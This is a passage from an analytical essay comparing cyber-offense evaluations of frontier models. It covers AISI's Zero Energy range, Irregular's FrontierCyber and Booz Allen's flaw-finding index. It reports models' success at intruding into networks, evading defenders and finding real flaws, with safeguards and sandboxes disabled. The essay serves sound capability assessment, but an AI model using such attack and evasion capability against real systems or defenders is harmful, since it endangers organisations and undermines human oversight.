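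The newer models may not be much better at staying hidden. On the evasion tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead in most of Irregular's other tests. An alert defender might therefore have stopped some of the attacks on Zero Energy, although the evasion tasks took place in a different environment.

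The absence of legacy clutter, such as old servers, forgotten accounts and programs that nobody dares to switch off, could have made Zero Energy either harder or easier for an agent. Attackers often find their easiest way in through clutter, so a network without it is harder to break into. But clutter also causes many of the problems that agents struggle with, such as outdated encryption, unfamiliar versions, misleading replies and dozens of harmless services to rule out. Zero Energy is also a small network, so an agent had far less to search than on the university's 8,000 machines. An agent could always beat Zero Energy and still waste its budget on a large, badly kept network, even if that network were less secure.

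On balance, the lack of real users probably made the range harder for the agents. People choose weak passwords, save them in files and open attachments from strangers. They also log in to machines all day, which leaves behind login credentials that an intruder can steal. The agents lost these ways in, though they also faced no one who might have noticed a strange window or a locked account.

The network had no cloud identity services, and it is hard to tell whether this made the task easier or harder. Zorz quotes AISI's remark that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today", because most organisations rely on cloud providers to manage logins. These services can add strong protections, but administrators can also misconfigure them. An agent that understands traditional Windows networks would need somewhat different knowledge to attack them. A model found a weakness in AISI's own cloud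 platform, which suggests that current models have some of this knowledge.

Two other conditions may have helped the agents a little. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so their updates were at least ten weeks old when the tests ran on 10 to 13 November. This made the attack easier if an agent used a flaw that a later update repaired, though many companies are just as slow to update. The goal was also narrow. With a hash, much as with a flag, the agent knows what to look for and when it has finished. An intruder who wants a company's research must work out which files are valuable and copy them without anyone noticing.

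AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which can make them refuse to attack but don't change their ability, so someone with ordinary access shouldn't expect the same results. But AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

### Real products in FrontierCyber

AISI built the Zero Energy network for a test, although it planted no weakness in it, whereas the targets in FrontierCyber are real, up-to-date products. Irregular gives the agent a concrete goal, such as changing a message that it shouldn't be able to change, and checks whether it succeeds. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

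| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, of 226 | 34 | 86 |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol but still failed 62% of them. Agents can therefore succeed against real products that have no planted weakness, but success is far from routine.

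The difficulty labels didn't predict success very well. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but only 30% of the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard ones. Irregular doesn't say how many challenges each group contains, so Astra's difference could be chance. It could also mean that models and people find different things hard.

Some of GPT-6 Astra's methods on a modern phone resembled those in Zero Energy. The model found that an application with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. It took the relevant system components apart to see how they worked, then confirmed its method on databases that belonged to its own test applications before touching the target message. This is independent evidence that the model at least sometimes tests ideas in a safe place first.

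A test that uses real products can still be unrealistic in places. In another challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which normally confines the damage from such a flaw. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. As in Zero Energy, where a Windows protection was missing, the discovery was genuine but wouldn't have been enough to take over an ordinary machine.

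Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", yet the model succeeded 11 times on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations apply the word to different things. Irregular tests whether a model can defeat a particular product, and a strong enough product may leave it no practical way in. Zero Energy is a network with many products, accounts and connections, where an attacker needs only one combination that works, and it also had the router error.

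Irregular's short, well-defined tasks gave little sign of how differently the two models would perform on Zero Energy. On the simulated network attacks among those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular's longer scenarios showed a wider gap than the short tasks, with success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra.

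Brittleness explains only part of this contrast. Zero Energy is longer and better defended than a short task, so it requires more skill as well as more adaptability. Still, Sol's 94% overstated how well it would do on Zero Energy.

### A planted flaw and an unseen flaw

Booz Allen compared planted and unplanted weaknesses more directly in the half of its Cyber Weapon Index that measures how well models find flaws. Each model examined two compiled programs without their source code. One was a small program in which the testers had planted a flaw, and the other was a large software library in real use with a subtle, previously unknown flaw.

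According to Booz Allen, nearly all the American and Chinese models, both open and closed, scored at or near the maximum on the planted flaw. On the real flaw, all nine leading models that it tested through their developers' online services scored zero. One of them analysed the right part of the library correctly but then judged it safe.

The published figures are hard to reconcile with this account. In the same paragraph, Booz Allen writes that Anthropic's leading models identified the real flaw and that Claude Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zeros refer to the scoring and not to every attempt. The nine models may also have excluded Anthropic's. The claim about the planted flaw has a similar problem. Eight of the 18 ranked models scored 0 overall for finding flaws. If that score includes the planted flaw, as Booz Allen's description implies,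 those eight can't have found it. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Nine scores of zero on a real flaw can be consistent with GPT-6 Astra's 86 successes on real products for several reasons. The simplest is that Booz Allen didn't test GPT-6 Astra. It did test GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model solved only 15% of FrontierCyber, so a failure on any one real target would not be surprising.

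Booz Allen also used a single real flaw, while FrontierCyber has 226 challenges. If nine models each had an independent 15% chance of finding a flaw, all nine would miss it 23% of the time. The models probably miss some of the same flaws, which makes nine failures on one flaw even more likely. A second flaw in a different library might have produced a quite different score.

The tasks also differ in how much freedom they allow. An agent in FrontierCyber can take any route to its goal, so if one idea fails, it can try another part of the product. Some challenges accept a known flaw. Booz Allen's models had to recognise one subtle mistake in a large volume of machine code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. A model could be good at finding some way into a product and still miss that mistake.

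Models may have learned to spot the sort of flaw that people plant in tests, but Booz Allen's comparison can't establish that they generalize poorly to other flaws, because the two programs differed in size as well as in the origin of their flaws. A subtle mistake in a large library is harder to find than an obvious one in a small program, whoever put it there.

Knowing that a flaw exists may matter too. Without that guarantee, the model that judged the vulnerable component safe had less reason to question its conclusion. Comparing models that are told the library contains a flaw with models that aren't would measure this effect.

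To separate the effect of a program's size from the effect of planting its flaw, Booz Allen could plant a flaw in the large library and look for a genuine one in a program as small as the first. Current models would be best for this, because the September scores are already out of date. In its October update, Booz Allen reports that Claude Opus 5 set a new high for identifying flaws in real software.
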